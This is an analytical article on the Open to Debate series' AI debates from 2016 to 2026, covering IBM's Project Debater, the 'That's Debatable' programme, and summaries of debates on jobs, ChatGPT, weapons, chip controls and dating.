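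Wallace-Wells first thought Natarajan had clearly won. After watching the debate three times, he noticed that Natarajan had never really rebutted the claim that preschool subsidies pay for themselves. Natarajan had argued that preschool could do a child "huge psychological damage" by revealing that other children were cleverer. Arthur Applbaum, a political philosopher at Harvard, told The New Yorker that Natarajan had offered standard objections that had almost no substance. He also doubted that listening to skilled debaters makes people better-informed citizens.

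Applbaum's criticism applies to Donvan's series as much as to IBM's machine. Donvan doesn't think he has seen anyone win without a strong argument. If Applbaum is right, Natarajan came close to doing that. But Natarajan's point about limited budgets was a real argument, and the side proposing to spend the money should have had an answer to it.

### "That's Debatable"

IBM and the series worked together again in 2020 on "That's Debatable", a Bloomberg television programme that Donvan hosted and IBM sponsored. The first episode, on 9 October, was a debate on whether it was time to redistribute the wealth. The debaters were the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, the former labour secretary Robert Reich, the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis and the economist Allison Schrager.

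Kahn (2020) explained in *IBM showcases latest A.I. advancements on Bloomberg’s “That’s Debatable” TV show* that the software's task this time was to summarise arguments the public had sent in through a website, not to debate. It discarded comments it scored as irrelevant and sorted the rest into those for and against the motion. Then it grouped comments that made the same point in different words, reduced each group to a short "key point" and counted how many people had made it. IBM had used 30,000 examples, rated by small groups of people, to teach the software to judge the quality of arguments. At one point in the series, the software processed more than 5,000 submissions.

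Donvan told Kahn that this was a much better way to involve an audience than calling on raised hands more or less at random. He has to reject many of the questions people ask in the hall because they are repetitive, badly put or "off in outer space". Clea Conner, then the chief executive, valued it because thousands of people could take part, compared with the 400 to 600 who could attend a live debate.

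The software also made use of repetition, which Donvan found a nuisance. Repeated questions waste a theatre audience's time, but the software counted how many people submitted the same argument. Those counts covered only people who had chosen to write in, so they were no substitute for an opinion poll. The audience can also see Donvan turn down a question and judge whether he was fair, whereas people watching the programme could not see which comments the software had thrown out.

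### Later language models

In 2021 Slonim and colleagues thought it implausible that a single neural network could handle a whole debate, and concluded that "humans still prevail" in debating. Soon afterwards, a single large language model could open a debate, answer an opponent and sum up, and, at least in written debates, could be as persuasive as a person.

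## What the series has asked about AI since 2018

Apart from the IBM events, the series has held or announced at least eleven debates about AI since 2018. Donvan moderated at least six of them.

| Date | Question or motion | Debaters | Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2018 | Automation will crash democracy | Ian Bremmer, Yascha Mounk v. Andrew Keen, Alina Polyakova | Not named |
| By early 2019 | All hail the driverless car! | Chris Urmson, Amitai Bin-Nun v. Meredith Broussard, Ashley Nunes | Not named |
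| 2 Sept 2022 | Will AI do more harm than good? | Daron Acemoglu v. Darrell West | Donvan |
| 24 Feb 2023 | Will ChatGPT do more harm than good? | Gary Marcus v. Keith Teare | Donvan |
| 14 May 2025 | Can the US outpace China in AI through chip controls? | Lindsay Gorman, Will Hurd v. Paul Triolo, Susan Thornton | Donvan |
| 10 June 2025 | Could dating an AI be better than dating a human? | Thao Ha v. Justin Garcia | Nayeema Raza |
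| 15 Sept 2025 | Wartime kill switch: human or AI? | Elliot Ackerman, Laura Walker McDonald v. Michael Horowitz, Jack Shanahan | Donvan |
| 25 Feb 2026 | Will AI make work obsolete? | Andrew Yang, Simon Johnson v. Chris Hughes, Rumman Chowdhury | Donvan |
| 16 April 2026 (broadcast) | Will the AI bubble burst? | Ryan Cummings v. Magnus Grimeland | Donvan |
| Autumn 2026 | Will generative AI enhance or stunt college learning? | Rumman Chowdhury, Ravi Pendse v. Gary Marcus, Cathy O'Neil | Not named |
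| 13 Nov 2026 | Should AI deepfakes be treated as protected political speech? | Nina Jankowicz, Robert Corn-Revere v. Susan Benesch, Ryan Calo | Not named |

In the debates through April 2026, the debaters named first argued for the motion or answered yes (or "human" in the warfare debate). The last two rows give only the teams. The 2022 debate had no audience vote, and no vote appears in the published summaries of the others.

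Donvan was the regular moderator in 2018, so he probably chaired the first two debates, but Open to Debate's *Do The Dangers Of Artificial Intelligence Outweigh Its Blessings?* names him only for the IBM match. On WNYC he listed the dating debate among those "we've done", so readers could easily credit it to him by mistake.

### Democracy and driverless cars

In the 2018 debate on democracy, Bremmer, who runs the political risk firm Eurasia Group and is now an Open to Debate trustee, and the political scientist Yascha Mounk argued that workers who lost their jobs to machines would stop trusting institutions and turn to authoritarian leaders. Keen and Polyakova, a fellow of the Brookings Institution, replied that these fears were overblown and that people had always adapted to new technology. Two years earlier, Keen had warned that AI would destroy professional jobs while a few companies owned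 the machines. It isn't clear whether he had changed his mind about jobs or only thought that democracy would survive their loss.

In the driverless car debate, Urmson, the head of the self-driving company Aurora, and Bin-Nun said the cars were safer and cheaper than human drivers. Broussard, a data journalist, and Nunes, an MIT academic, said the cars were less safe than they seemed. They also raised the ethical question of how software should make decisions when lives are at risk, which can't be answered with accident figures.

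### "Will AI do more harm than good?"

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and West, who directed governance studies at Brookings, agreed on most of the facts in their 2022 debate. Open to Debate (2022) published the transcript.

Acemoglu answered yes, but only for AI "on its current path". He said that companies and governments that were already powerful controlled the data and used AI mainly for advertising, surveillance and automation, all of which deepened inequality. West answered no. He said that new technologies had always caused trouble at first and that people had then controlled them with laws, as they did when they made cars safer with seat belts and airbags. He blamed AI's problems on decades in which the United States had left the big decisions to private companies, but he saw the backlash against those companies now turning into law. His example was California's privacy law, which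 affects the whole country because companies can't really build one AI for California and another for Utah.

Donvan thought the two disagreed mainly about where things were heading, and he asked Acemoglu why he wasn't more optimistic. Acemoglu replied that societies don't adjust automatically, and that taking the adjustment for granted makes it less likely to happen. Medieval mills raised output, he said, but the lords and religious authorities who controlled them made people pay exorbitant prices to use them. In Britain's early textile industry, wages fell, working days grew longer, and conditions took more than a hundred years to start improving. This is a strong answer to the argument that people have always adapted, which Keen and Polyakova had used in 2018, because the adjustment took longer than a working life.

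Donvan asked West, who had said that technology was not the only cause of inequality, whether AI was already driving inequality compared with the other causes. West conceded that it was, but argued that unfair taxes and weak welfare policies mattered more. He said America had grown more equal between 1945 and the 1970s because of public investment, social security and unemployment pay. Acemoglu agreed about the taxes, but said research by him and others showed that automation had been a major source of inequality for four decades, largely because incomes had fallen behind among the groups who used to do the automated work. He acknowledged that this evidence came from technologies that preceded AI, such as industrial robots and office software. It supports his case only if companies use AI in the same way.

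West said that mobile phones let farmers and fishermen in poor countries sell beyond their local markets. Acemoglu used the same example to support his own argument. Citing the economist Rob Jensen's work on fishermen in Kerala, India, he pointed out that the phones gave them better information and new things to do with it, without replacing anyone. He thought a technology's effect on workers depends on how much it replaces what they do and how much it adds to it, and that AI was leaning too far towards replacement.

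Donvan asked Acemoglu to name industries. When Acemoglu began with manufacturing, Donvan stopped him, calling it the easiest example. Donvan wanted to hear about people who "might be sitting comfortably right now". Acemoglu said that office and clerical workers had already felt more of the impact than factory workers.

They also disagreed about democracy. Acemoglu said that platforms that depend on advertising need to hold people's attention, so their algorithms promote extreme and sensational material. West didn't defend social media, but he considered voter suppression, gerrymandering and the Electoral College more fundamental threats. He warned that blaming technology makes people feel powerless. Acemoglu replied that he was blaming a business model, which people could change, though with great difficulty.

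Donvan also read aloud an AI-generated answer to the debate's question. He called the "AI engine" Anthropic, which is the name of the company that makes the Claude models, then not yet released to the public. The answer listed benefits such as diagnosing disease and risks such as bias, lost jobs and failure to control advanced AI. According to the answer, AI would "likely have a net positive impact" if people dealt with the risks. Acemoglu asked whether West had written it, and West said it was exactly his view.

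Acemoglu then said that such systems parrot their training data without understanding it, while West compared them to a more sophisticated form of content analysis. Neither treated the answer as evidence, and they were right not to, because it was one reply from one AI company's system and mostly repeated familiar arguments from both sides.

### The ChatGPT debate

Five months later, Donvan moderated a debate on the same question about a single product, ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. Open to Debate (2023) listed fears that it would eliminate jobs, spread disinformation and weaken people's ability to reason and write. The series promoted the debate with a newsletter that was written as if by ChatGPT and asked readers for donations. According to Open to Debate's newsletter, Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, would warn of racist and sexist output as well as disinformation.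 Teare, a technology entrepreneur, would argue that a system able to process so much data could help with problems in health care and the environment.

Donvan's best question in Open to Debate's *Will ChatGPT Do More Harm Than Good?* (2023) came about 22 minutes in, according to a viewer's transcription in the comments, when he asked Teare to respond to Marcus's charge that ChatGPT threatened democracy. Teare said that conspiracy theories and lies already existed, and that the charge assumed democracy couldn't cope with such a wide range of beliefs. He mentioned an online theory that, because he was a leftist as a student, his whole career had been a secret pursuit of revolution. He said people were the real cause of the problem, because ChatGPT learned from what they had written.

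This didn't deal with what Marcus had said, and Donvan repeated the point that ChatGPT sounds calm, logical and authoritative, so people may not feel any need to check what it tells them. Teare agreed. He said he wouldn't use it for news analysis or for an essay on Hobbes and Locke, but he thought people were clever enough to tell good uses from bad ones. He was relying on users' judgement just after accepting that the chatbot's tone could make them less careful. Teare had spent his career in technology, and other users may not know as well as he did when to distrust it.

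### Will AI make work obsolete?

Acemoglu and West had argued about who would gain from changes in work. In February 2026, Donvan moderated a debate at Johns Hopkins University's centre in Washington on whether people would still need to work at all. Yang, a former presidential candidate, and Johnson, an MIT economist who had shared a Nobel Prize with Acemoglu, argued that work would become obsolete. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, and Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, argued against them.

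Open to Debate's *Will AI Make Work Obsolete?* (2026) outlines two sides. One fears that AI will become so efficient that it puts nearly every job at risk and causes mass unemployment. The other argues that AI will add to what workers can do, and that people's drive to work stayed strong through the industrial and information revolutions. The weakness of the second argument is that wanting to work doesn't create a job, because somebody still has to find it worth paying a person for something a machine may do more cheaply.

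The word "obsolete" made Yang and Johnson's case harder to argue, because AI could put millions of people out of work without making work obsolete. Yang and Hughes disagreed about whether jobs would disappear, but they were closer on policy than the question suggests. Yang had run for president on a promise of $1,000 a month for every adult, and Hughes co-founded the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income.

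The debaters also discussed AI in education, self-driving cars and the unemployment rate, according to Open to Debate's *Debate on Artificial Intelligence and Workforce With Chris Hughes and Andrew Yang*. One reader commented under the episode that debates about AI and jobs concentrate on people with degrees, and suggested looking at people who don't have that option. Donvan's question to Acemoglu about comfortable professions had moved the 2022 debate toward people with degrees, but that was a useful correction after the talk about factories.

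### Weapons, chips, investment and dating

The warfare debate took place at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, and its question was less clear than its title suggests. Shore Fire Media's *How Should A.I. Be Used in Warfare?* (2025) defined the "kill switch" as a way to shut down or override autonomous weapons. But the release also said the human side wanted weapons to be remotely piloted at all times, and Donvan later summed up the question as whether to give AI control of weapons. These positions differ because an army could let a weapon choose its own targets and still give an officer a switch to turn it off, but a rule that people must always pilot weapons would forbid such a weapon.

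Both teams in Open to Debate's *Wartime Kill Switch* included someone with defense experience. Ackerman, a former Marine and CIA officer, argued the human side with Walker McDonald, an adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross. Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued for AI with Horowitz, a political scientist. Their case rested on AI's speed and ability to process data. Speed is a stronger reason for letting software shoot down an incoming missile than for letting it decide which people to attack.

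Open to Debate's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?* noted that, in the week of the debate, the White House rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of limits on chip exports that was about to take effect, and expanded controls aimed at China. Gorman, a technology policy researcher, and Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer, argued that controls could keep the United States ahead. Triolo, a consultant, and Thornton, a former diplomat, argued that they couldn't. One objection was that the controls could hurt American companies in the long run, especially if other countries kept selling to China.

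In the bubble debate, Cummings, an economist at Stanford, faced Grimeland, a venture capitalist. WNYC's *Will the AI Bubble Burst?* bases the case for a bubble on valuations that have grown faster than the underlying businesses, and on computing and energy costs that could prevent long-term profits. Open to Debate's *Will the AI Bubble Burst?* gives the reply that industries from drug-making to defence already use AI, and that the data centres and chips behind it will last. That is a good reason to expect AI to survive a crash, but a crash could still happen because investors can pay too much for a useful technology.

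Raza moderated the dating debate before a sold-out audience at the Comedy Cellar in New York. Ha, a developmental psychologist, argued yes, and Garcia, who directs the Kinsey Institute and advises the dating company Match, argued no. Open to Debate's account describes AI helping teenagers with confusing feelings, and carers and quarrelling couples with emotional difficulties. Those uses would make AI a good aid to human relationships, but not necessarily a better partner.

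### How the questions changed

The 2016 motion was that people should not trust the promise of AI, and MPR News' *Intelligence Squared debate* (2016) introduced it with the prospect of super-intelligence and autonomous machines. In 2022 and 2023 the series asked whether AI does more harm or good. By 2025 it was asking about export controls and weapons. Questions about particular uses leave debaters less room to agree that AI could be good or bad depending on policy, as Acemoglu and West did for much of their hour.

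But the questions did not move neatly from broad hopes to practical decisions. The series had already debated driverless cars by early 2019. Of the seven questions from 2025 and 2026, only those on the kill switch and deepfakes are directly about what people should do. Most of the others are predictions about jobs, share prices, students and the race with China.

Donvan told WNYC in May 2026 that the series had debated trust in AI ten years earlier, that "a lot of years went by", and that it had then held several AI debates in the past year. It held five between mid-May 2025 and April 2026, but it had also debated AI in the intervening years. The debate on automation and democracy came only two years after the 2016 debate, and Donvan himself moderated AI debates in 2019, 2022 and 2023.

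The table has two long gaps. The longer one lasts about three and a half years, from the driverless car debate to September 2022. The other is the 27 months after the ChatGPT debate, when AI was already getting heavy news coverage. Neither gap is certain, because the series' look back at its AI debates stops in 2019 and its current press list starts in 2025. The table could easily be missing a debate from the years between.

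### Extinction and loss of control

None of the eleven debates was about whether AI could cause human extinction, whether people could lose control of it, or whether developers should stop building it. No such debate appears in Open to Debate's press announcements, which run to November 2026, or in the list of recent AI debates that Donvan gave on WNYC. The series may still have held one, because the announcements leave out the warfare and bubble debates, and the series put on about 45 debates and forums in a single recent year.

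Near the end of a 2022 episode, Donvan raised the idea of "cyborgs taking over" and Elon Musk's warning about a conscious, ambitious AI that wants people out of the way. He said he guessed neither guest would take it very seriously, and asked whether it was "just crazy, fun, scary talk" or had something real in it.

West said he wasn't worried at all, because most AI could do only one thing well, though he might worry in 500 years. Acemoglu agreed, and said that nothing on the current path led even remotely to superintelligence. He added that talk of it was making people drop their guard against more relevant problems "in two ways", but Donvan thanked them both and ended the discussion before he explained what they were.

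West's reason was out of date within three months, when ChatGPT came out and could write essays, poems and computer code. Acemoglu's other argument, that fear of superintelligence distracts people from inequality and surveillance, doesn't depend on what AI can do now. But it doesn't show that the fear is wrong, since people can face both kinds of danger at once.

The choice of guests mattered more than Donvan's wording. The debaters in 2016 had also treated a machine takeover as remote or as a distraction. In both debates, Donvan had to make the case for worrying himself, in a question or two, because nobody on stage believed it strongly enough to defend it. A debater who believed it that strongly could have asked West why he was so sure about the next 500 years.

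### Donvan's own remarks on AI

Donvan himself has said little about AI, most of it in the 2022 debate. He told listeners that their phones were studying and learning from them, and that "it is a relationship between us and AI". He left the question of whether that relationship was healthy to his guests.

His most sceptical remark was about driverless cars. He recalled being on panels in 2016 and 2017 where people predicted that the highways would be full of them by 2020. By 2022, he said, this hadn't happened, and he thought Acemoglu's doubts about AI's promises challenged optimism "to a degree". West replied that the cars would become much more common within 10 to 20 years, starting with taxis and trucks. Driverless cars did become established commercially as taxis.

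Donvan was more impressed by machines that used language. He said the answer from Anthropic's system was in "pretty darn good English and made sense", and he remembered Project Debater making "very cogent arguments". He also joked that the audience's preference for Natarajan might show some human bias, and said the vote had not been overwhelming, though by the series' own scoring Project Debater lost heavily.

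Many of Donvan's other comments on AI are questions or summaries of what a guest has just said, so they are poor evidence of what he thinks. In 2022 he pressed Acemoglu to be more optimistic, and later used Acemoglu's doubts to challenge West's optimism. When he spoke of algorithms that "push our buttons", he was checking that he had understood Acemoglu's argument about advertising.
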